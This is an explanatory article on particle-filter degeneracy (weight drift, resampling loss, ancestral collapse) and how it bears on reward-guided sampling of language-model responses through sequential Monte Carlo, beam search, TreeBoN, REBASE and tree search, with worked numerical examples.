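# Lessons from particle filter degeneracy for sampling candidate responses in AI alignment

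## What is a particle filter, and why compare it with sampling from a language model?

A particle filter is a statistical algorithm that keeps a population of guesses about something unknown, weighs them against new evidence, and replaces the poor guesses with copies of the good ones. Engineers began using particle filters in the 1990s to track moving objects from noisy sensor readings. Developers of language models now use much the same process on text.

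A language model might be given a hard mathematics problem. It writes the first few lines of 16 separate answers, and a second model scores each fragment. A program then draws 16 fragments with replacement, favoring those with higher scores, so high-scoring fragments tend to appear several times and low-scoring ones tend to disappear. The language model adds a few more lines to each drawn fragment, and the scoring and drawing repeat until there are 16 finished answers. The developer keeps the best answers and trains the language model on them.

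If one fragment scores far higher than the others in the first round, all 16 finished answers may begin with it. The training set then contains 16 versions of one approach, which is a bad one if the scorer misjudged the fragment. Users of particle filters have studied this loss of variety for decades and have ways to measure and reduce it. How much of their knowledge applies to text depends on how closely the two procedures match.

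### Writing and scoring responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the text so far. To write a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and everything written before token $t$. Because the model draws each token at random, the same prompt can give different responses on different runs, and these responses are the candidates.

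Developers rank candidate responses with a reward model, which is trained to score complete responses as a proxy for human judgement or correctness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a score $r$ so that response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a response that scores 2 higher wins about 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores affects this probability, so a score of 3 is meaningless without another score to compare it with.

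A process reward model scores partial responses while the language model is still writing them, usually at the end of each reasoning step. Its training labels typically mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert points out that such a label describes the step and does not necessarily show whether the response is on the right path. A search that copies high-scoring fragments could therefore copy one that contains no errors but does not lead to a correct answer.

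The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N complete responses from an unchanged language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. Because responses are scored only when complete, one that goes wrong in its first line still takes as much computation as a good one. Particle methods score partial responses during generation, so that computation can go to continuing the more promising ones.

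### Training on the winners

Developers can also generate and select responses to produce training data. In what Lambert calls rejection sampling, they generate 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, rank them with a reward model and fine-tune the language model on the top ones. The rule for selecting responses affects variety. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each, taking the best response per prompt covers all five prompts, while taking the five best responses overall includes two responses to one prompt and none to another.

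Developers also build preference pairs, each a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and train the model to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A strong model often decides which response is preferred. The responses can come from models other than the one being trained. According to Lambert, the chosen responses for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one. When a model produces responses or pairs that are then used to train it or its successor, they are self-generated alignment data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several filters for such data, including the correctness of the final answer, adherence to safety principles, and the model's own judgment. It warns that a model that both writes and judges responses may amplify its own biases, a problem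 that repeated training rounds can compound.

### The reward-tilted target

Selecting by reward changes the distribution of responses. A common way to state which distribution one wants is the reward-tilted target:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the base model's distribution $p$, multiplied by an increasing function of reward and divided by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ gives reward more weight relative to the base model's probabilities. Suppose response A is nine times as likely as response B under the base model, but B's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the reward difference multiplies the odds of B relative to A by about 2.7, so A is still more than three times as likely. With $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is about 55, and B becomes six times as likely as A. A very large $\beta$ leaves the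 base model's distribution almost unchanged, while a $\beta$ near zero puts almost all the probability on the responses with the highest reward.

The same target sits behind ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. That training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible $\pi$ under this objective is exactly $p^*$. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, rearranges the objective into

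$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = p^*$. So a developer can approach $p^*$ by changing the model or by changing how they sample from the original one.

Korbak and colleagues also showed that, without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the single highest-reward response, however accurate the reward model is. The objective alone can therefore eliminate variety, even if the sampler has no defects.

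### Importance weights

Drawing from $p^*$ directly is infeasible, since $Z$ is a sum over all possible responses. Importance sampling gets around this. One draws from a distribution $q$ that is easy to sample, called the proposal, and attaches to each draw a weight:

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{q(y)}$$

Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights removes the unknown $Z$. It also cancels any constant added to every reward, which is useful because reward models determine only the differences between rewards.

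Suppose the proposal produces cautious answers 80% of the time and blunt ones 20% of the time, while the target distribution is half of each. A cautious draw gets weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a blunt draw gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In a typical batch of ten, the eight cautious answers have a total weight of 5, and so do the two blunt ones. Weighting cannot add a blunt answer to a batch that has none.

When the base model itself is the proposal, $p$ and $q$ cancel and the weight is just $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. However, the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the proposal, according to a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis cited in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When responses are long and high rewards are rare, few if any draws will land where the target puts most of its probability.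 Sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes particle filters, moves towards the target in short steps and corrects the samples after each one.

### The algorithm, for tracking and for text

In its original setting the unknown is a hidden state $x_t$, say the position and speed of an aircraft at time $t$, and the evidence is a series of noisy radar readings $o_1, o_2, \dots$. The tracker wants the filtering distribution, the probability of each possible present state given all readings so far. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2022) writes its update as Bayes' rule: $p(x_t \mid o_{1:t})$ is proportional to $p(o_t \mid x_t)\, p(x_t \mid o_{1:t-1})$, the fit to the newest reading times the prediction from the earlier ones. The bootstrap particle filter, which *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for System Identification* (2015) calls the first working particle filter, approximates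 this with N particles, each a guess at the state:

1. **Extend.** Move each particle forward by a random draw from the motion model, $p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of the new reading, $p(o_t \mid x_t)$, and normalise the weights.
3. **Resample.** Draw N particles with replacement, with probabilities equal to the weights. Reset all weights to 1/N and return to the first step with the next reading.

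The likelihood comes from a description of the sensor. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) describes a version in which the sensor error follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the error is 10 metres, a particle's weight is multiplied by 0.61 when its predicted reading is off by 10 metres, and by 0.011 when it is off by 30 metres.

For text, a particle is a partial response. The difficulty is that the reward in $p^*$ belongs to the complete response, and resampling has to happen earlier. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore introduce a score $V_t$ for partial responses, which they learn and call a twist function. It stands in for the value that $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ will have on average over the possible continuations. At the last step it equals $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ itself. The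 cycle then runs as follows, starting from N copies of the prompt:

1. **Extend.** Draw the next piece $y_t$ of each response from the proposal $q$, often the base model.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each weight by $\dfrac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})} \cdot \dfrac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}$ and normalise.
3. **Resample.** Draw N partial responses with replacement in proportion to their weights, and reset the weights. Repeat until all responses are complete.

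Many implementations resample only when the weights have become very uneven. A step can add more than one token. In one experiment in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), each step ends when the model has written a full line of Python.

Dividing by $V_{t-1}$ makes the intermediate scores cancel. If a response's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.4, the two factors are 1.6 and 0.5, and their product is 0.8, the last score divided by the first. Across a whole response, only the final reward remains. Mistaken scores along the way therefore do not change the final distribution if there are enough particles, but with 16 particles they can, because resampling may permanently delete a fragment before later scores correct the mistake.

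Practical systems are often less exact. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) score each partial response with a process reward model, exponentiate and normalise the scores to get probabilities, and resample in every round without dividing by the previous score. This favours responses with a high total score over all rounds, so the target differs from $p^*$ and early overestimates no longer cancel. The method still worked well on mathematics. With a budget of 64 responses per problem, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 74.4% of the MATH500 benchmark problems, against 58.6% for best-of-N and 49.9% for a single answer. For a stronger, mathematics-trained model, the lead over best-of-N shrank to four points, 87.0% against 83.0%.

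### Where the two procedures correspond

| Tracking an object | Sampling text |
|---|---|
| Hidden state at time t | Partial response after t steps |
| Motion model | Base language model |
| Sensor reading | None; the algorithm assumes a verdict of "acceptable" |
| Observation likelihood | Process reward |
| Filtering distribution | Reward-tilted target |

The last row is an approximate match, because a filtering distribution is over the present state given the evidence so far, while the reward-tilted target is over complete responses and so depends on text the model has not yet written.

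The differences in the rows on readings and likelihoods matter more for alignment. An engineer can test a radar against aircraft at known positions and record its errors. Sensor models can be wrong too, but each new reading brings outside evidence, and if the noise is independent from one reading to the next, a particle that one reading favoured by luck will probably get a lower weight from a later one. In the formulation of Puri and colleagues, the "observation" is always that the step was accepted, so it brings no new evidence from outside. The same learned network scores the same growing text in every round, so an error in its scores is likely to recur in the same direction.

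Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found such errors in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. They took 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems, estimated by repeated sampling how often each led to a correct answer, and compared this with the process reward. The scores were consistently too high. Normalising would remove the error if it multiplied every weight by the same factor, so the harm comes from overrating some partial solutions more than others. Reward models for open-ended responses have further weaknesses. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4, when used as judges, favour long responses and ones that resemble their own. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators in two prominent projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, which makes it doubtful that there is a single true reward to learn.

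*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful contrast because its target involves no reward. A small model drafts "particles", and the method weights them by a large model's probabilities. The target is the large model's own distribution, and the program can compute every ratio exactly. The remaining error comes from using a finite number of particles, and accuracy stayed within 3% of the large model's.

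Korbak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in sampling with a reward model: the target may fail to express what people want, or the sampler may fail to reach the target. Theory about particle methods mostly addresses the second. For example, Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that if the error in the partial scores is of order 1/T, where T is the number of steps, the computation needed grows polynomially with T instead of exponentially. This error is the gap between a partial score and the average score one step later, so it does not measure whether the final reward is right. If the reward model overrates flattering answers, using more particles will reproduce that bias more faithfully.

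## How do particle filters lose diversity?

Theory about particle methods mostly describes very large populations, but a system that samples text may run only 16 particles. A population that small can lose variety in its weights, its members and its ancestry. Without resampling, the weights become uneven. Resampling evens them out by deleting some particles and copying others, which leaves fewer distinct particles. After many rounds of resampling, all the particles end up descending from a single one.

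### Weights drift apart

Without resampling, a particle's weight is multiplied by a new factor at each step, so small differences between particles' factors compound. If one particle's factor is 10% higher than another's at every step, its weight is 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and 117 times as large after 50.

Differences that come purely from chance compound too. Suppose the logarithm of each factor is an independent draw from a bell curve with variance $s^2$. The logarithm of the whole weight is then a sum of $t$ such draws, and its variance is $ts^2$. A common measure of how many particles still count is the effective sample size (ESS), which is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds everything. In a large population, the ratio of ESS to N is close to the squared mean of the weights divided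 by their mean square, and for these weights both have simple formulas:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N} \approx \frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{e^{ts^2}}{e^{2ts^2}} = e^{-ts^2}$$

With $s = 0.5$, a typical step raises or lowers a weight by a factor of about 1.6. After 10 steps the effective fraction is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%, so about 8 of every 100 particles count. After 40 steps it is $e^{-10}$, and one would need some 22,000 particles to have the equivalent of one good one. (A population of only 100 usually measures better than the formula predicts, because it often happens to contain none of the rare, enormous weights that dominate the average.)

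The drift does not depend on the bell curve, which only makes the arithmetic easier. In *On sequential Monte Carlo sampling methods for Bayesian filtering*, Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu (2000) extended an earlier theorem to show that the variance of the weights can only increase over time when a filter builds its proposals step by step. In practice, they write, all but one of the normalised weights are close to zero after a few iterations. Most of the filter's computation then goes to particles that contribute almost nothing.

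*A Tutorial on Particle Filtering and Smoothing* (Doucet and Johansen, 2008) illustrates the scale of the problem with a target of 1,000 independent bell-curve variables, each with standard deviation 1, and a proposal that differs only in having a standard deviation of 1.2. A filter without resampling needs around $2 \times 10^{23}$ particles to estimate the target's normalising constant to within about 10%. If the filter resamples at every step, the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially, and by the tutorial's formula about 5,000 particles are enough. The example somewhat overstates the benefit of resampling, because each variable is independent of the earlier ones, so deleting a particle's history loses nothing that later steps need.

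When sampling text, how quickly the weights become unequal depends on how the method computes them. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies a sampler that weights each response by the product of the model's confidence in each token. If one response averages 95% confidence per token and another 90%, the first has about 6 times the weight after 32 tokens and about a million times after 256. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the intermediate scores cancel. With the base model as proposal, a response's length therefore does not by itself affect its weight, but the choice of $\beta$ does. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the log-weights $r/\beta$ have standard deviation 2, and the effective fraction is $e^{-4}$, about 2%.

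### Resampling deletes particles

Resampling immediately removes weight degeneracy by giving every particle weight 1/N. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, made resampling central to their bootstrap filter and also described its drawback. When a new measurement fits only a small part of the population, most particles are wasted and the filter selects the few good ones many times over. They concluded that for many interesting problems the number of distinct values "may rapidly collapse", a problem known as sample impoverishment. Doucet and Johansen, however, use that term for weight degeneracy, in which very few particles have significant weight.

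One of their experiments, in which the filter tracked a target from its compass bearing alone, shows how severe the selection can be. They added a test that rejected any particle far from the next measurement, and drew replacements until 4,000 had passed. While the target was moving almost straight along the observer's line of sight, the test rejected 10 to 100 candidates per step. When the target flew past and its bearing changed quickly, the number rose to about 100,000.

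Resampling also deletes particles when there is no reason to prefer any of them. Statisticians call the basic scheme, with its N independent draws, multinomial resampling. If all weights are equal, a given particle escapes one draw with probability $1 - 1/N$ and all N draws with probability $(1 - 1/N)^N$. The expected number of survivors is therefore

$$N\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N\right]$$

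When 16 particles have equal weights, multinomial resampling keeps an average of 10.3 distinct particles. If the particles are partial answers, nearly six of the 16 are lost on average, even though they received the same score as the rest. The surviving fraction falls slowly towards $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, as the number of particles, N, grows, so a larger population loses about the same share. Resampling schemes with less randomness avoid this particular loss because they keep every particle when the weights are equal.

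Resampling removes more distinct particles when the weights are uneven. A particle with weight $w$ survives with probability $1 - (1 - w)^N$. Suppose one of 16 partial answers holds half the total weight and the other 15 share the rest equally. Each of those 15 has a 58% chance of disappearing. On average, the top-weighted answer receives eight copies, and about 7.3 distinct answers remain. If the top-weighted answer contains a mistake that the scorer missed, a correct answer among the other 15 is more likely than not to disappear in that round.

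Ahmadi and colleagues measured such losses in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in block by block. With multinomial resampling, between 9.1 and 11.7 of the 16 particles left no descendants at each resampling event. With equal weights, chance alone would remove 5.7, so uneven weights account for the rest.

Diversity depends as much on what happens to the copies after resampling as on how many there are. In a tracker, the next step moves each copy by its own random amount, so identical guesses about an aircraft's position soon differ. Gordon and colleagues credit this motion noise for the basic filter's good performance on one of their test problems, where 500 particles were enough. They warn that without such noise, all N particles may quickly collapse to a single value.

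A language model also adds fresh randomness, but only to the text it has yet to write, so two copies of a half-finished proof can end differently but will share the same first half. Even their endings may be similar. If the model gives one continuation a 95% probability, both copies will write it at least 90% of the time. Counting distinct finished responses can therefore overstate a population's diversity, since 16 different strings may all follow the same plan.

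The closer statistical parallel to a written prefix is a fixed unknown, such as a sensor's noise level, that a filter must estimate along with the moving state. The basic filter draws candidate values for it only at the start. Doucet and colleagues expected "a very rapid impoverishment" in such problems. Samplers whose particles do not move by themselves have the same difficulty. Seljak (2024), in *Persistent Sampling*, notes that resampling a population of fixed size leaves many identical particles, and that separating them again can take long runs of random moves.

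### Family trees shrink to one ancestor

Repeated resampling gives the particles a family tree. Each particle has one parent in the previous round, and several particles may share the same parent. Tracing the particles' ancestry backwards shows how much of the early variety has survived.

Consider two of 16 particles after a round of multinomial resampling with equal weights. Each chose its parent independently, so they chose the same one with probability 1/16. The chance that they still have different ancestors $t$ rounds back is $(15/16)^t$. To count the distinct ancestors of the whole population, one can apply the survival formula again at each generation. If $q$ distinct particles exist at one level of the tree, they have on average $N - N(1 - 1/N)^q$ distinct parents. For 16 particles the numbers are:

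| Rounds back | Chance that two particles have different ancestors | Average number of distinct ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 10.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 52% | 2.9 |

Most of the original variety is gone within five rounds, but the last few lineages take much longer to merge. When $k$ ancestors remain, each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs merges with probability $1/N$ per round, so the average wait for the next merger is about $2N/(k(k-1))$ rounds. Adding up these waits from $k = N$ down to $k = 2$ gives $2(N - 1)$ rounds, or 30 for 16 particles. The true average is slightly lower because several pairs sometimes merge in the same round. The final merger alone takes 16 rounds on average, and its timing varies widely from run to run.

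Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, proved a version of this result that allows unequal weights. If the ratio of the largest possible weight to the smallest is bounded, the expected number of rounds back to a common ancestor is at most a constant times $N \log N$, however long the filter has run. They describe the ancestral tree as a single trunk with a small crown of recent branches. In simulations of a plankton population, with 128 particles and up to 1,000 steps, the crown stopped growing while the trunk kept lengthening.

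Their bound is more useful for its form than for its numerical value. For 16 equally weighted particles, the constant in the proof gives about 400 rounds, whereas direct calculation gives 30. The constant also grows as the weights become more uneven, which the authors call unrealistic because uneven weights should make lineages merge faster. They believe merging is slowest with equal weights, but did not prove it.

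*Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (Koskela, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) quantifies the effect of uneven weights. Under multinomial resampling, two particles share a parent with probability equal to the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/ESS. In the earlier example, where one answer holds half the weight, the ESS is 3.75 and the probability is 27%, compared with 6% for equal weights. If every round were that uneven, all 16 particles would share an ancestor after fewer than ten rounds on average. The paper also proves that, for large populations, the time back to the common ancestor of any fixed number of particles grows in proportion to N. A developer who wants varied beginnings to survive twice as many rounds therefore needs about twice as many particles.

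Resampling schemes with less randomness slow the loss of diversity but seldom stop it. Brown, Johansen and colleagues (2020), in *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications*, showed that the particles' family trees keep the same limiting shape under a broad class of such schemes, once time is rescaled. Simulations by Jacob and colleagues are consistent with this. The exception is a filter whose weights stay exactly equal, in which case systematic resampling, one of these schemes, prevents the loss entirely.

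When lineages merge, the surviving one may have lasted by chance rather than because it was best. Suppose 8 of 16 partial answers use algebra and 8 use geometry, no continuation switches method, and the scorer rates all of them equally. The expected share of algebra stays the same in each round, but the actual share changes at random, and a method that disappears cannot return. After enough rounds, half of all runs contain only algebra and half contain only geometry. An average over many runs would still be correct, even though each run has lost one of two equally good methods.

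Resampling less often preserves ancestry, but it lets the weights become more uneven between resampling steps. Koskela and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two kinds of degeneracy. A better proposal eases the trade-off. Doucet and colleagues ran a filter with 100 particles that resampled only when the ESS fell below a third of the number of particles. The filter resampled in 40% of steps when the proposal ignored the newest measurement, and in 16% with the best possible proposal, which takes that measurement into account. For text, the equivalent of a better proposal would be a language model that already tends to write what the scorer rewards.

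### Why this hurts text more than tracking

A particle filter used for tracking can usually still work well after all its particles have come to share one ancestor. In another test by Doucet and colleagues, a bootstrap filter with 100 particles followed a simple moving object for 500 steps, resampling at every step. By the calculation above, 100 equally weighted particles share an ancestor after about 200 rounds of resampling, so by the end of the run all of them very probably descended from one particle hundreds of steps earlier. The bootstrap filter's average error was still 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the Kalman filter, which solves that problem exactly.

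The tracker is protected because it reports only where the object is now, and motion noise keeps the current guesses distinct. Old errors also fade in many physical systems. For example, an aircraft's position an hour ago has little bearing on where it is now once the radar has supplied fresh readings. Jacob and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, the sampling error for the current state stays constant over time, while the error for whole paths typically grows at least as fast as the square of the time. Doucet and Johansen conclude that any method that relies on full paths will fail if it runs for long enough with a fixed number of particles, because resampling keeps the current state well represented but makes the estimates of past states worse.

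The reader of a language model's response receives all of it, including the opening lines that every particle may now share. Suppose a program writes a 40-line solution with 16 particles and resamples after each line. Even with equal weights, the first ten lines or so will typically be the same in all 16 solutions. Early lines can also keep affecting later ones, whereas an aircraft's early motion matters less over time. If line three defines a variable wrongly, line 30 may still depend on it. If the shared opening is sound, the lost alternatives were not needed for that answer, but if it is wrong, the remaining computation goes into different ways of completing a flawed opening.

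Shorter runs still lose diversity, but less of it. With ten rounds of resampling and equal weights, about three of 16 founding lineages survive. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Ahmadi and colleagues report that an average of 5.2 of 16 lineages survived with the model LLaDA-1.5, but only 1.1 with Dream-7B. In a typical Dream-7B run, then, all 16 finished answers came from the same first fragment.

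Statisticians who need whole paths can restore lost diversity when they track an object such as an aircraft. Doucet and colleagues store every particle from every time step, including those that left no descendants, then work backwards from the last step, reweighting each particle by how plausibly it leads to the particles one step later. A deleted particle can regain weight because an aircraft's future depends only on its present state, so two particles with similar positions and speeds can share a future. To work on text, the method would have to attach the ending of one response to the beginning of another. A language model can compute the probability of the combined text, but an ending that refers to its own earlier steps will rarely fit a different beginning, so the method would recover few of the discarded beginnings.

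## How do tree-structured methods choose which partial responses to extend?

A deleted beginning is hard to recover in text, so the rule for choosing which beginnings to delete matters a lot. A particle filter draws the beginnings to keep at random, in proportion to their weights. Most programs that search over responses use other rules and grow a tree in which the prompt is the root, each new piece of text is a branch, and responses with the same opening share early branches. The rules differ most in how they treat a branch that scores badly early on.

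### Beam search deletes it

Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a report from the company that hosts many open models, describes the usual form of step-level beam search. With room for 16 partial solutions and four continuations for each survivor, it works like this:

1. Sample 16 first steps independently from the language model.
2. Score each one with a process reward model and keep the best four.
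3. Sample four next steps from each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until the solutions are complete.

The search permanently discards any branch outside the top four. The four branches kept at the second selection can all be siblings, and all 16 solutions then share the same first step. Hugging Face saw this in its own trees when one step got a high reward and the whole tree collapsed to it.

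The method still did well on average. With the small model Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500, beam search with a budget of 4 solutions matched best-of-N with 16, and a budget of 16 matched best-of-N with 256. But beam search tended to do worse than best-of-N on the easier problems, especially with large budgets.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove that beam search can easily lose the best response. Their version ranks prefixes by the language model's own probabilities, which it estimates by repeatedly drawing next tokens, and uses a reward model only on finished responses. In their example, the right token has probability 1/C at every step, with C at least 50. If the search makes C²/16 or fewer draws per prefix, it loses the best response at least half the time. When the right token has a probability of 2%, this can happen even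 with 156 draws at each step, among which that token would appear about three times on average. The vocabulary is so large that rare tokens can, by chance, be drawn often enough to displace it.

Ignoring tokens that turn up too rarely reduces the required number of draws to roughly C, provided the best response is also likelier than its rivals at every length. He and colleagues give an example where this condition fails and a beam of width 1 deletes the best response with probability at least 3/4, however many draws it makes. More draws make the estimated probabilities more precise, but this doesn't help when a wrong beginning has the higher true probability.

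Using a reward model to rank the prefixes brings in a different problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider one correct candidate among $n$, where the correct one is better by $\Delta$ and every score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best-scoring wrong candidate gets a bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ from luck alone. This exceeds the real advantage of the correct candidate once

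$$n > 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the advantage is twice the noise, the limit is about eight candidates. If it is three times the noise, the limit is 91. (The estimate is cautious, because a beam that keeps several candidates can keep the correct one even when it does not come first.)

Whether a wider beam helps depends heavily on the scorer. One set of experiments tested beam widths of 1 to 4, with up to 16 candidates per step. When the score was the model's own confidence in its text, widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for a Llama model and 3.9 for a Mistral model, and made no difference for a Qwen model. When a trained process reward model did the scoring, the same change raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

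### TreeBoN prunes by segment

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies much the same rule to open-ended requests, where text does not divide neatly into steps. It cuts the maximum response length into equal segments and prunes after each one. In the paper's example, the prompt is a question about whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. TreeBoN generates eight openings, discards six, including one that answers yes, and generates four continuations of each of the two that call unicorns mythical.

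Their standard setting has 128 responses, four segments and four continuations per survivor, so each pruning keeps 32 partial responses and deletes 96. The limit of four continuations slows the growth of any one lineage, but the 128 finished responses still come from at most 32 of the original openings and could come from as few as two.

Pruning this early requires a score that works on unfinished text, but ordinary reward models learn from complete responses. When Qiu and colleagues scored responses at a third of their length, the scores had little correlation with the final reward. They instead used a model fine-tuned by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They scored each token by how much more likely the fine-tuned model was to write it than the original model was, and gave earlier tokens more weight in the total.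 With equal compute, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answers to those of best-of-N in about 60 to 65% of comparisons. TreeBoN still can't recover a response it prunes by mistake, but a better partial score makes such mistakes less likely.

### Separate subtrees and softer allocation

Hugging Face addressed collapse with Diverse Verifier Tree Search, which splits the 16 partial solutions into four subtrees of four. Within each subtree, the program repeatedly keeps the best step and samples four continuations of it. A weak branch can still lose its place, but only to a competitor in its own subtree, so four separately sampled beginnings last to the end however uneven the scores are. The drawback is that a subtree must keep its best step even when another subtree deletes a better one. In Hugging Face's tests, ordinary beam search did better with small budgets, while separate subtrees did better with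 large ones.

The particle equivalent would be four small filters that never exchange particles.

REBASE, a method that Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ETS*, describe and build on, avoids a hard cut-off. If there are $N$ continuations to share out, a partial response with score $R_i$ receives

$$W_i = \left\lceil N\,\frac{\exp(R_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(R_k/T)} \right\rceil$$

where $T$ controls how evenly the program shares them. The brackets mean rounding up, so even the weakest branch gets one continuation. This is close to resampling with the randomness removed. Hooper and colleagues report that REBASE keeps more varied responses than beam search and is more accurate at the same width.

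Keeping varied partial responses uses more memory, because responses that share a beginning can reuse the same stored intermediate results. Some partial responses also differ only in wording. For example, two first steps might both define average speed as distance divided by time. ETS groups partial responses by meaning and tries to keep members of as many groups as possible while pruning the rest. On MATH500 with 256 continuations, this cut the stored data by a factor of 1.8, and accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 52.0% for REBASE.

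### Monte Carlo tree search neglects it but can return

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaGo, never prunes in its standard form. It repeats a cycle. Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branch at each fork until it reaches the edge of the tree. It adds a new piece of text there, estimates how good the result is (often by writing the response to the end), and updates the average score of every branch on the path. The usual measure of promise is an upper confidence bound:

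$$U_i = Q_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the average score of everything tried so far below branch $i$, $n_i$ is the number of visits to that branch, $n$ is the number of visits to the fork, and $c$ sets the strength of the second term, the exploration bonus. Each visit to a branch shrinks that branch's bonus and, by increasing $n$, slightly raises the bonuses of the others. If scores are bounded, the program must therefore eventually return to every branch.

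The search can take a long time to return to a neglected branch, because visits to the fork must rise from 10 to 10,000 for the branch's bonus to double. A fork also has far more possible continuations than a program can list, so in practice the program samples a few, and the guarantee covers only those.

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *TreeRL* that Monte Carlo tree search produced about twice as many different responses as independent sampling with the same amount of computation, but was less likely to include a correct one. Tree search of this kind is also slow on current hardware because it builds responses in many small consecutive rounds.

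Some tree searches keep lookahead but drop the exploration bonus. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) argues that exploration is mainly useful for learning which states are valuable, and that a trained process reward model already provides this information. Its lookahead search continues each candidate for a few steps, scores the result, and then prunes as beam search does. This bases each score on more of the response, but the search cannot return to a branch it has pruned.

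### One example under three rules

Suppose a program has four openings for a proof, A, B, C and D, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C leads to a correct proof. Beam search of width 2 keeps A and B and writes two continuations of each. Multinomial resampling draws four times with probabilities of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, in proportion to the scores. The upper-confidence rule starts by visiting each opening once. For simplicity, let $c = 0.5$ and assume every later visit to an opening gives the same score as the first.

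| Opening | Score | Continuations under beam search | Average copies under resampling | Chance that resampling deletes it | Share of the next 24 visits under the upper-confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 9% | 19 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 24% | 3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 52% | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 66% | 1 |

Beam search deletes C every time. Resampling keeps it in 48% of runs but has a 9% chance of losing the top-scoring opening. The upper-confidence rule returns to C on the fifteenth visit. If that visit produced a correct proof with a score of 1, C's average would rise to 0.65 and the next visit would also go to C. With only 14 visits, though, the rule would never return to C, just as beam search never does.

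REBASE lies between these. With 16 continuations to share and $T = 0.2$, the setting that Hooper and colleagues used, its formula gives 13, 3, 1 and 1. (The total is 18 because of the rounding up.)

### Trees that fork where the model is uncertain

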